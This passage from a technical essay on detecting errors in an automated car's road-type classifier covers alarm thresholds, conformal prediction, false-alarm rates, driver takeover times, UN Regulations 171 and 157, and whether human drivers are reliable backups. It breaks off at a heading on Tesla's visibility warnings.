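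The car may also have a less disruptive option than an alarm. In a medical example from *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025), software decides alone when the probability of heart failure is below 5 per cent or at least 80 per cent, and sends the other patients to a doctor. If errors were weighted the same way but no doctor were available, the single threshold would be 20 per cent. An automated car could similarly ease off the accelerator at a moderate probability of error and sound the alarm only at a high one. However, the medical thresholds rely on the assumption that the doctor is always right, whereas slowing down does not always prevent harm.

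### Why the rule needs calibrated probabilities

The rule compares p with a ratio of costs, so p has to match the real error rate. If the threshold is 1 per cent and the classifier is 99.9 per cent confident, the detector sets p to 0.1 per cent and gives no warning. But if outputs with that confidence are wrong 3 per cent of the time, the car should have warned the driver. This can happen even when the detector is good at ranking errors above correct outputs.

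*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the probabilities need to be accurate only at the threshold, because above and below it the order of the scores is enough. But accuracy is hard to check at a threshold of 1 per cent. Among 1,000 outputs with a true error rate of 1 per cent, engineers would expect ten errors, but a count of ten is consistent with any rate from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent.

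According to *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024), calibrated probabilities lead to the best decisions that can be made from the classifier's output, but the image itself may allow better ones.

Probabilities that were accurate in the laboratory become wrong on the road if errors are rarer there. This affects any detector whose training data contained extra errors, such as Kuhn's predictor, which learned from equal numbers of disengagements and uneventful drives. Elkan proves a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds:

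p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

Here b is the share of errors in the training data, b′ is the share on the road, and p′ is the corrected probability. If half the training examples are errors but only 1 per cent of outputs on the road are wrong, the correction lowers a stated probability of 90 per cent to 8 per cent. The correction assumes that errors on the road resemble those in the training data, which may not hold for a new kind of junction.

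### Choosing the threshold from known errors

Engineers who do not trust the probabilities can choose an acceptable share of missed errors and find the threshold that achieves it. A standard value such as 0.5 is a poor substitute, as Sandireddy (2026) shows in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*. Two camera-based fire detectors had AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.995, but at a threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3 per cent of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4 per cent.

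The alternative is a form of conformal prediction. Engineers collect n examples of known errors, sort their scores from lowest to highest and take as the threshold the score in position

k = α(n + 1), rounded down,

where α is the acceptable share of missed errors. With 39 known errors and α = 5 per cent, k is 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. If a new error comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 40 positions among the old ones, so it falls below the threshold at most 5 per cent of the time. With fewer than 19 known errors, k is zero and the car has to raise an alarm for every image.

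In Sandireddy's tests, thresholds chosen in this way kept the average share of missed images below targets of 10, 5 and 1 per cent. The detectors raised false alarms on 1.2 to 3.0 per cent of harmless images at the 5 per cent target, and on 6.7 to 21.9 per cent at the 1 per cent target. Some fires had a score of zero, so a strict target lowers the threshold towards zero.

The target applies only to the average over all fires. At the 5 per cent target, the detectors still missed more than 8 per cent of the images that showed smoke without flames, often the earliest sign of a fire. A road-type detector could likewise meet its overall target while missing most motorway endings, if these are a small share of all errors.

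Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied the method to a system that warns drivers when another vehicle is about to get too close. They calculated that about 30 dangerous examples are enough to guarantee a missed-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent without too many false alarms. On two sets of recorded drives, the missed-alarm rate stayed within the limit, and many set-ups had a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent.

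The examples should come from different drives, because thirty images of one motorway ending are closer to one example than to thirty. The guarantee applies to each dangerous situation separately, so failures can still cluster, as Luo and colleagues note. Clustering matters little to a driver who may meet one such situation in a lifetime, but a manufacturer could see the warning fail in many cars at the same junction on the same day.

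A threshold can stop meeting its accuracy target when conditions change. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested models that choose among written options and act alone only when their confidence is above a threshold. A threshold set on English text to give 95 per cent accuracy reliably reached that level in only 8 of 51 other language settings. A car that crosses a border may need a new threshold for the same reason. Even without such a change, a threshold that just met the target on the sample, with no margin for chance, failed to meet it reliably in 147 of 190 tests.

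### One hour of driving

Suppose the detector checks one road-type decision a second and 1 per cent of the decisions are wrong. In an hour, 36 decisions are wrong and 3,564 are right. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the wrong decisions and flags only 1 per cent of the right ones misses about four errors. It raises about 32 true alarms and 36 false ones, so more than half of its alarms are false.

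The proportion of true alarms falls as the classifier improves:

| Decisions that are wrong | True alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 162 | 34 | 83% |
| 1 per cent | 32 | 36 | 48% |
| 0.1 per cent | 3.2 | 36 | 8% |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.3 | 36 | 0.9% |

The false alarms hardly change, because nearly all the decisions in every row are correct. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) described the same problem for collision warnings in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms precede one, even when the detector is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate.

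This detector can still be worth using under the cost rule. At the ratio of 99 to 1, and assuming that every correct alarm prevents the harm, the 36 false alarms and four missed errors add up to about 390 units an hour, compared with 3,564 for a car without a detector. But the driver would hear an alarm every 53 seconds on average. The calculation gives every false alarm the same weight, but drivers who hear many of them may stop responding to correct alarms.

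### Three flagged decisions in a row

A common way to reduce false alarms is to warn the operator only after several flagged decisions in a row. If the flags were independent, the chance that three successive correct outputs are all flagged would be 0.01³, or one in a million. The car would then raise a false alarm about once every 280 hours instead of 36 times an hour. The chance of flagging three successive errors would fall to 0.9³, or 73 per cent, but an error lasting ten seconds would still trigger the alarm 99.5 per cent of the time.

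Waiting for the third flag delays the alarm by two seconds. At the end of the motorway in the running example, this leaves the driver 5.5 seconds to take over instead of 7.5. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) gives the general rule that waiting for K flags reduces the false-alarm rate from α to roughly α^K and adds a delay of at least K − 1 decisions.

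The gain depends on flags being independent, and on a real road they are not. A low sun or a wet surface that causes one false flag will probably cause the next. If the hour's 36 false flags came in nine runs of four seconds each, the three-flag rule would leave nine false alarms an hour, about 2,500 times as many as if the flags were independent.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) measured the dependence between a classifier's errors within series of ten images of German traffic signs, with simulated rain, darkness, dirt and other disturbances. The classifier was wrong on 7.9 per cent of single images. A majority vote over all ten images was wrong 3.7 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 per cent if the errors had been independent.

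The same assumption also produces false confidence. If the classifier has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong on each of three images, multiplying the three chances gives 0.1 per cent. Groß and colleagues found that such products greatly understated the chance of error. They got better estimates from a decision tree that learned from real image series how often the vote was wrong, using features such as the share of earlier classifications that matched it.

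Waiting helps partly because the car gets closer. *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a method that waits until a traffic-sign classifier gives the same answer for several images in a row, and reports that the early images have more errors because the sign is small and blurred. A distant junction is hard to classify for the same reason, but a car approaching a queue uses up braking distance while it waits for a better view.

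Checking more often shortens the delay. At five images a second, requiring three flags in a row adds only 0.4 seconds. But successive images are then more alike, so the rule removes fewer false alarms. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), a study of alarms in business processes, recommends tuning the threshold and the number of successive flags together. For example, requiring more flags in a row might permit a lower threshold, which would catch errors whose scores are only moderately high.

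### Counting events instead of frames

Errors last for several seconds, so counting single decisions is a poor measure of what the driver experiences. The hour's 36 wrong decisions might belong to four events lasting 12, 10, 10 and 4 seconds. The four missed decisions could be the whole of the shortest event, so that the driver gets no warning of it, or the first second of each event, so that every warning comes one second late.

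*SzCORE* (2024), a framework for testing programs that detect epileptic seizures in brain recordings, gives rules for counting events. It merges events less than 90 seconds apart, counts a seizure as detected if an alarm overlaps it, with some tolerance before and after, and reports false alarms per day. For a car, the merging gap would have to be a few seconds, and false alarms would be reported per hour of driving.

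Scoring alarms only by whether they overlap an error is too lenient. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) points out that in seizure detection, an alarm that never stops overlaps every seizure, yet may count as a single false alarm. *SzCORE* prevents this by splitting any event longer than a set maximum. A road test also needs a deadline, because an alarm in the last second before the queue overlaps the error but comes too late for the driver to brake.

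*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts events in this way for planned paths that would lead to a collision. A run of dangerous images forms one episode, and a monitor detects it by raising an alarm at any time from three seconds before the episode starts until it ends. Because the test data cover only 50 minutes, the study compares monitors at 0.5, 1 and 2 false alarms a minute, far more than a driver would tolerate. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor's true rate is below one false alarm an hour would take about three hours of driving, even if it raised none in that time.

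### What the BATON benchmark predicts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, had enough driving to test predictors at such low rates. Their benchmark contains 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people in cars with Level 2 assistance, and 3,593 moments at which the assistance was switched on or off. A predictor sees five seconds of data and estimates whether a change will follow within the next three seconds. There are separate tasks for three situations:

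- The driver is about to switch the assistance on, which the benchmark calls a handover.
- The assistance is about to end, and the predictor can see the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel. This task is called takeover detection.
- The assistance is about to end, but the predictor cannot see those inputs, and its data stop at least one second before the driver acts. This task is called takeover anticipation.

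These events are not necessarily system failures, because the labels record whether the assistance was on but not why it ended. In 92.5 per cent of takeovers, the driver braked, accelerated or steered shortly before the assistance ended, perhaps only to take an exit. The table gives the share of events predicted by the model that did best at one false alarm an hour. All figures except those in the last column are percentages.

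| Task | 0.5 false alarms an hour | 1 an hour | 2 an hour | 1 an hour, at least 2 seconds ahead | Median notice at 1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | 4.1 | 7.3 | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.0 s |
| Takeover detection | 26.7 | 28.1 | 29.5 | 24.0 | 3.0 s |
| Takeover anticipation | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.25 s |

Takeover detection looks the most useful, but it relies mainly on the driver's inputs. At one false alarm an hour, it found about 61 of 217 takeovers, and most of those drivers would already have been taking over when the alarm sounded. Without those inputs, the best model predicted two of 92 takeovers. Longer recordings, video and larger models did not help much, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the data contain few signs of a coming takeover.

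The notice in the table is the time before the assistance switches off, not the time before a possible crash, and the benchmark caps it at three seconds. Takeover detection was particularly poor when steering and speed assistance ended together, which leaves the driver with the most to take over. At the model's normal threshold, it caught 30 per cent of these events, compared with 79 per cent when only the steering assistance ended.

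These results seem to contradict those of Kuhn's predictor, which predicted more than 86 per cent of disengagements seven seconds ahead. Much of the difference may come from the threshold, since Kuhn's predictor would give about 54 false alarms an hour in ordinary driving. The cars and the reasons for ending automation also differed. Neither study shows how many road-type errors a detector could catch at one false alarm an hour, because a camera can see traffic lights but may not be able to detect that a driver wants to leave the motorway.

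### Good ranking with late alarms

A detector can separate failures from successes very well and still raise its alarms too late. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers saved the state of the simulation at regular points in each attempt and restarted it several times from each point, either letting the robot continue or first making it perform a short recovery movement. The latest useful moment for an alarm was the last point from which the robot still had at least an even chance of success.

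In one set of 66 failures, only 14 had such a point if the robot just continued. With the recovery movement as a second option, 34 did, and the latest useful moment came at a median of step 64 out of 220. One monitor, which measured how long the arm had gone without moving more than a centimetre, caught 88 per cent of the failures, but its alarm came at step 133 on average.

The monitor's AUROC was 0.979 when calculated over whole attempts, but 0.637 over only the early part. Every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so even a count of elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly by the end. The alarms were late partly because the chance to recover often ended early. An alarm at a random moment would also have been too late in about 73 per cent of recoverable failures.

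Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms the monitor could afford if each alarm stopped the robot and started a new attempt. Stopping early saves time on failures, while a false alarm wastes an attempt that would have succeeded. The two balance when the false-alarm rate is

failures per success × average saving per failure / cost of a false alarm.

In units of the loss from one reset, this monitor's figures were 0.159, 0.079 and 1.24, which give a limit of 1.0 per cent on the false-alarm rate. For a detector that recognised every failure immediately, the limit would have been about 3 per cent. The researchers set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on one set of attempts, but the rate was 7.25 per cent on new ones, so the robot would have done better with no monitor. In a harder test, where 34 per cent of attempts failed, a different monitor reduced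 the loss.

These limits do not apply to cars, where a missed error can do far more harm than a wasted attempt. But an alarm in a car also has a latest useful moment. If the driver in the running example needs four seconds to take over, the car travels 120 metres before the driver takes over and another 75 while braking, so the alarm must come at least 195 metres from the queue. With one decision a second from the sign onwards, only the first four of the ten decisions come early enough. A detector that flags the last nine catches 90 per cent of the wrong decisions. If the car waits for three flags in a row, the alarm comes at 210 metres and the driver can still stop, but if it waits for five, the alarm comes at 150 metres, too late to avoid hitting the queue.

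## Warning the operator in time

An alarm is useful only if the operator can still prevent the harm when it sounds. For a car approaching stopped traffic, engineers can check this by adding up the distances that the car covers while the detector recognises the error, the driver takes over and the brakes stop the car:

distance needed = v × (detection time + takeover time) + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed and a the deceleration.

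### A budget of 200 metres

Suppose the car in the running example now travels slightly faster, at 110 km/h (30.6 metres per second), and the traffic lights first become detectable when the car is 200 metres from the queue. The driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a takeover time of 2.7 seconds. The table compares a detector that needs one second with one that spends two more seconds filtering out false alarms.

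| | One second of detection | Two more seconds of filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30.6 m | 91.7 m |
| Takeover | 82.5 m | 82.5 m |
| Braking | 77.8 m | 77.8 m |
| Total | 190.9 m | 252.0 m |

If detection takes one second, the car stops nine metres short of the queue. With the filter, a driver who reacts just as fast starts to brake only 26 metres from the queue, and the car hits the last vehicle at about 90 km/h.

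The budget also limits the driver's takeover time. Braking takes 78 of the 200 metres and detection 31, which leaves 92 metres, or 3.0 seconds, for the takeover. That is only slightly more than the average driver needs, so the spread of takeover times matters as much as the average.

### What 129 experiments found

The figure of 2.7 seconds comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Most participants sat in a driving simulator with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals while the car drove itself at Level 2 or above. Experimenters measured the time from a warning, or from a critical event on the road, until the participant braked, steered or pressed a button.

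Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Each of the 520 values is an average for a group of drivers, so the standard deviation describes variation between conditions, not between drivers. The group averages ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, with the longest from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

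A designer needs to know how long the slow drivers in each group take to respond. Suppose that takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow reactions. About a third of drivers would then need more than 3.0 seconds and hit the queue. To give 95 per cent of drivers enough time, the system would have to allow 5.2 seconds for takeover, and the detector would have to receive its first evidence about 267 metres from the queue.

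Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates the effects of different conditions. The first row of the table describes a driver at Level 3 who is watching a fixed screen when an alarm sounds, with a collision no more than eight seconds away and no other traffic to consider. Each of the other rows changes one of these conditions.

| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time | Distance at 110 km/h |
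|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.15 s | 66 m |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 | 1.62 s | 50 m |
| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 s | 55 m |
| No visual task | 1.95 s | 60 m |
| Other traffic to consider | 2.58 s | 79 m |
| No sound | 2.66 s | 81 m |
| Device held in the hands | 2.71 s | 83 m |
| No urgent danger | 3.43 s | 105 m |

The model multiplies the effects, so a driver who is holding a phone and also has to consider other traffic would take about 3.25 seconds on average. Even the average driver would then be too late for the queue.

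Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers with three seconds available took over after 1.14 seconds on average, while those with seven seconds took 3.04 seconds. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat. A long takeover time can therefore be a sign of a careful driver, and a short one may only mean that the danger was close. Zhang and colleagues also describe two other reviews of how much time drivers need. According to one, less than seven seconds is insufficient for a fully distracted driver, while the other found ten seconds adequate.

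Drivers will probably react more slowly on real roads. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car, and the averages exclude drivers who never reacted. Most experiments also tested each person more than once, and people were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. A driver who meets a road-type alarm for the first time, perhaps after months of uneventful motorway driving, has not had that practice. One extra second would raise the distance needed from 191 to 221 metres.

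Recent recordings of everyday driving do not yet fill this gap. The BATON labels do not record why the assistance ended, so they cannot be used to determine how quickly those drivers would have responded to a warning.

### From the first reaction to understanding the road

A takeover begins before the driver touches the controls and continues afterwards. The driver notices the warning, looks at the road, works out what is wrong, chooses a response, and moves hands and feet back to the wheel and pedals. Many experiments measure takeover time only until the steering wheel has turned two degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of its travel, when the car is hardly slowing. If the driver needs another half second to press the pedal fully, the car can travel up to 15 metres further, more than the nine-metre margin in the example.

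Regaining full control takes much longer. *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after the automation switched off. At 110 km/h, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time. Drivers did better when the automation switched off at regular, predictable intervals than when it switched off because they had been looking away.

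At the queue by the traffic lights, the driver doesn't need to understand much, because braking is correct whatever the road type. Other road-type errors require more understanding, such as when the car has mistaken a two-way road for a motorway and moved into the oncoming lane. The driver then has to work out which lane is the right one and whether it is free. Zhang and colleagues note that in several experiments, drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering. These responses would look successful in a test that recorded only takeover time.

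### Sound, vibration, light and speech

A warning light alone is a poor way to get a distracted driver to take control. In experiments that compared the two directly, drivers took control 1.41 seconds sooner with a sound than with a visual warning, and vibration gave the same advantage. At 110 km/h, a car travels 43 metres in that time. Each comparison rests on no more than five studies, and the advantage of sound is smaller in the statistical model, at about half a second. Both results favour adding sound or vibration to the light, which a driver who is reading may not see.

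More elaborate warnings have so far done little to help drivers take over faster. Warnings that indicated the direction of the hazard did not shorten the average takeover time, although they might still help the driver choose the right response. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend working on driver preparation and earlier detection rather than new kinds of takeover request.

Their analysis does not separate spoken warnings from tones. Speech can tell the driver what is wrong, but a sentence such as "Motorway has ended, brake now" takes about two seconds, in which the car travels 61 metres. It would make sense to sound a tone first and add the words while the driver is already reaching for the controls. An urgent message should also name the action before the reason. "Road type uncertain" describes the state of the software but doesn't tell the driver what to do.

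Warnings can also come in stages. If the map shows that the motorway ends in a kilometre, the car can announce this calmly and sound an urgent alarm later if the driver has not taken over. Drivers who could anticipate a takeover request responded about half a second sooner. A staged warning helps little when the first evidence appears 200 metres from the queue, because a gentle first stage lasting two seconds uses up as much distance as the filter in the table.

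### Showing the driver how uncertain the car is

A car can show its uncertainty continuously instead of warning the driver only when it passes a threshold. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested this with 59 drivers in a simulator, in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*. Drivers who saw how certain the car was about its abilities took control faster when they needed to. They also trusted the automation less and spent more time looking at things other than the road.

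The result is encouraging, but drivers who look away more because the display shows high confidence are depending on the display. At the end of the motorway, the classifier may still give "motorway" a probability of 0.97, so a display based on its confidence would reassure the driver just when a warning is needed. A display that also used the map, the visible features and the condition of the camera would be less likely to reassure the driver wrongly. The findings on simpler displays are less favourable. Zhang and colleagues found that lights at the edge of the driver's view, which indicated the state of the automation or the surroundings, had almost no effect on takeover time.

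### When the car gives no warning

When the detector misses an error, the driver has to notice the danger unaided. In comparisons within the same experiment, drivers who received a takeover request responded an average of 0.58 seconds sooner than drivers who received none. Across all the experiments, however, the average response time was longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds). This is probably because tests without a request usually involved Level 2, where drivers were supposed to be watching the road, so the second comparison does not show that warnings slow people down.

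Operators who are watching the road may still fail to avoid a crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a test-track experiment in which participants supervised a car that had driven itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did nothing to avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes.

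Victor and colleagues concluded that many of these drivers had seen the object but had not understood that they needed to act. This form of overtrust should worry designers of road-type detectors most. A driver may see the traffic lights and assume that the car has detected them too. An alarm can correct this assumption, which eye-tracking hardware cannot detect.

### What false alarms do to drivers

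Researchers distinguish two user tendencies that unreliable alarms affect. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, and reliance is the tendency to assume all is well when it is silent.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) measured both in 32 students who did a tracking task while monitoring a simulated system with an automatic alarm. An alarm that missed problems mainly reduced reliance, so participants checked the system more often themselves. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more than misses did.

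Students at a computer have less at stake than drivers on a motorway, so the effect may differ in size on the road. Lowering a detector's threshold to catch more errors can still leave the driver less safe if drivers then act on a smaller share of its alarms. For example, if a detector catches 90 per cent of errors and drivers act on 70 per cent of its alarms, they respond to 63 per cent of the errors. If it catches only 75 per cent but drivers act on 95 per cent of its alarms, they respond to 71 per cent.

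Drivers will probably tolerate an alarm better if they can check it. If the car announces "traffic lights ahead" and the driver then sees them, the driver learns that the alarm means something, even when no braking was needed. If the car only chimes, and the road type it flagged turns out to be correct, the driver learns to distrust the alarm. Car makers could also keep the urgent sound for errors that require immediate action, and use a quiet message when the only consequence is a lower speed.

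### What the UN requires at Level 2

UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, has two regulations that govern warnings in many of the countries that approve cars under UN rules. One of them, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers driver control assistance, which is Level 2. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road.

The regulation sets the latest moment for each warning. The table lists these moments for a driver who looks away from the road while travelling at more than 10 km/h and does not look back.

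| Time since looking away | What the car must have done by then | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Asked the driver to look at the road | 153 m |
| 8 s | Repeated the request more intensely, with sound or vibration | 244 m |
| 13 s | Told the driver to take control immediately | 397 m |
| 18 s | Started its response to an unavailable driver | 550 m |

The regulation lets manufacturers warn earlier or skip stages. But a car that used all the time allowed would not protect a driver who looked away at the end-of-motorway sign, 300 metres before the queue. The first request would come about halfway to the queue, and the stronger one 56 metres before it, which is less than the braking distance. These rules are meant to regain an inattentive driver's attention, and separate rules apply when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for.

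Under those rules, the car must "aim to detect" its system boundaries. When it detects that it has crossed one, it must notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a controllable way. If it detects that it is approaching a boundary, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time". The regulation does not specify this lead time in seconds. Manufacturers must also list any boundary that the car cannot detect and convince the approval authority that this does not make the system unsafe.

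The requirement to document undetectable boundaries may be the most useful one for a road-type classifier. A manufacturer that knows its classifier often misses the end of a motorway would have to explain what protects the driver there. UNECE also lists determining the road type as one strategy a manufacturer may use to keep the car controllable, so a wrong road type could undermine part of the safety argument. Every car with such assistance must also have automatic emergency braking.

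### Road type as a condition for taking hands off the wheel

Amendments to Regulation 171 have made the road type more important. According to UNECE's *UN R171* (2024), the first series allows a car to start manoeuvres itself and to omit requests to put hands on the wheel. According to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), a UN committee adopted a further series in June 2026 that extends these manoeuvres beyond motorways.

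The regulation defines a highway as a road that prohibits pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. During the negotiations, experts proposed another category, the "highway-like road", on which a car could also withhold hands-on requests. The proposal in UNECE's *UN R171* defines it as a road with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more and a physical barrier. Such a road has no marked pedestrian crossings, level crossings or junctions, but pedestrians and cyclists may use it.

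A classifier that relied on the camera could easily confuse the two, because the only difference might be a sign at the last entrance. The end of the motorway would also be awkward, because if the speed limit stayed at 80 km/h, the 400 metres between the sign and the traffic lights might qualify as "highway-like", and the car could let the driver keep their hands off the wheel until shortly before the junction. According to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's expert objected that the concept did not fit the country's road classification, and Norway's expert asked what its safety benefits were. The term nevertheless appears in UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), a list of late changes to the newest amendments.

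### What the UN requires at Level 3

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. Amendments adopted in 2022 raised its maximum speed to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes (UNECE, *UN R157*, 2022). When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop. It waits at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, the car should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

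The regulation distinguishes events known in advance, such as a motorway exit on the route, from unexpected ones. For a known event, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. At 110 km/h, the car travels 306 metres in ten seconds and another 117 metres while braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared. It must therefore issue the demand at least 422 metres before the end-of-motorway sign, or 722 metres before the queue. Almost every driver in the experiments would have taken over by then.

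A car cannot ask the driver to take over for an unexpected event until it detects the event. If the end of the motorway is on its map, the car gives the driver more than ten seconds of warning, but it may give only three if it depends on a classifier that has mistaken the road type.

Regulation 157 also deals with distraction. UNECE explains that a car's built-in displays must stop showing films or other entertainment as soon as the car issues a transition demand. The rule doesn't cover handheld phones, although handheld devices slowed drivers more than fixed screens did. A separate EU rule may help a little. Shu (2026) reports in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* that it requires all new cars to warn distracted drivers.

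### What the car should do if nobody responds

A ten-second wait is too long when the queue is 200 metres away, so the car has to act before it is clear whether the driver will. If the detector catches the error after one second, the queue is still 169 metres ahead. The car could stop in that distance without the driver's help by braking at a steady 2.8 metres per second squared, less than half the braking in the example.

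The alarm may be false, and needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, so slowing gently is a compromise. If the car starts to brake at 2 metres per second squared as soon as the detector detects the error, and the driver then brakes at 6, the driver has 5.5 seconds to take over instead of 3.0.

Gentle braking also removes much of the conflict between warning the driver quickly and avoiding false alarms. The car could start slowing at the first flagged decision and sound the alarm only if the flags continued for two more seconds. That would still leave the driver 3.5 seconds. If the flags stopped before then, the car would have slowed by about 14 km/h without sounding the alarm. These figures assume a dry road and a following driver who notices the brake lights, so the car should also check the distance behind it.

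If the driver remains disengaged after the warnings, Regulation 171 requires the car to come to a safe stop by itself. Cars that can change lanes under certain conditions must also be able to do so during such a stop on a highway, and should move towards a slower or emergency lane where that is possible and safe. But if the road type is wrong, the car may treat a cycle lane or a bus stop as an emergency lane. When the road type is uncertain, it would often be better for the car to slow down in its own lane with the hazard lights on.

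### Warning a remote worker

A remote driver has the same distance in which to react as a driver in the car, but can use less of it because the video takes time to arrive and the braking command takes time to return. At 110 km/h, the car travels nine metres during a total delay of 0.3 seconds, which uses up the whole margin in the example. The remote driver also cannot feel the car slow down or hear the traffic, and sees only what the cameras transmit. If dirt on the lens caused the wrong road type, it also obscures the remote driver's view.

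The takeover times from simulators do not apply to a worker who supervises several cars, because that worker must first find out which car is in trouble, where it is and what it was about to do. The worker may also be busy with another car. If one worker supervises 20 cars, and each car raises one alarm an hour that takes a minute to resolve, the worker is busy for 20 minutes of every hour. About one alarm in three then arrives while another is still open. A dust storm or a faulty map update could set off many alarms at once.

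A remote warning therefore suits a car that has already made itself safe, because the worker then has time to look. The car slows down or stops, then sends the worker its map position, a few seconds of video from before the alarm, and a question that a person can answer reliably, such as whether the road ahead has traffic lights. If the connection fails, the car stays where it is or continues at a speed suited to the road type that requires more caution. The new UN rules for fully automated systems, which do not allow a remote fallback user, take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

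### Can a person be a reliable backup?

For Level 2, regulators assume that an attentive driver can compensate for the car's errors. UNECE acknowledges in Regulation 171 that a car may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules, and relies on the driver's continued involvement to make up for this. The best argument for this approach is that people and neural networks make different mistakes. A driver did not learn about roads from the classifier's training images, and can recognise an unusual junction that every network in an ensemble would miss. Even in the track experiment, where the danger appeared suddenly and without warning, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided a crash. Few of the error detectors described earlier would do as well on confident errors.

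Supporters can also point out that the driver's performance can improve. Practice, sound, vibration and earlier warnings all shorten the response time, and cameras can now check that the driver is looking ahead. According to UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), the head of the task force responsible for Regulation 171 explained during the negotiations that each set of amendments adds new uses rather than fixing safety deficiencies in earlier amendments.

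Critics reply that drivers become worse backups as the automation improves. The European Transport Safety Council argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that people are notoriously bad at supervising a machine for long periods and intervening in a split second. It adds that cameras can tell where a driver is looking but not whether the driver's mind is on the road. UNECE concedes both points in the introduction to Regulation 171, where it says that drivers relax their supervision as a system improves and that monitoring cannot directly assess mental disengagement. The 21 drivers who crashed while looking at the object are strong evidence for the critics' view.

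A Level 2 driver is responsible even for errors that trigger no alarm, which also raises a question of fairness. The motoring federation FIA argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that at higher levels of automation, responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving.

The critics have the stronger case when a road-type error at motorway speed triggers no warning. A driver with three seconds to react might still prevent a crash, but a manufacturer should not count that driver as a safeguard that works nearly every time. The supporters are more convincing when the car can announce the end of the motorway well in advance, because most people take over within a few seconds and the car can stop by itself if they don't. Errors that a detector catches late fall between these two cases, and their outcome depends more on whether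 the car slows down at once than on how the alarm sounds.

The dispute matters in Europe, where EU governments may vote on Tesla's assisted driving system on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). In April 2026, ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objected to hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads, where misclassifying the road is more likely to endanger pedestrians and cyclists. Data on how such systems perform in use would help governments decide. But when China's representative asked the UN working party whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier rules before extending them, the chair could only invite delegations to submit data.

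## What crash investigations show about late and missing warnings

Official investigations provide some evidence of how warnings work on public roads. No published investigation appears to concern a road-type classifier, but they examine the same steps, from the network's error to the human response. The most relevant one concerns cars that should warn the driver when their cameras no longer have a clear view.

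### Tesla's visibility warnings

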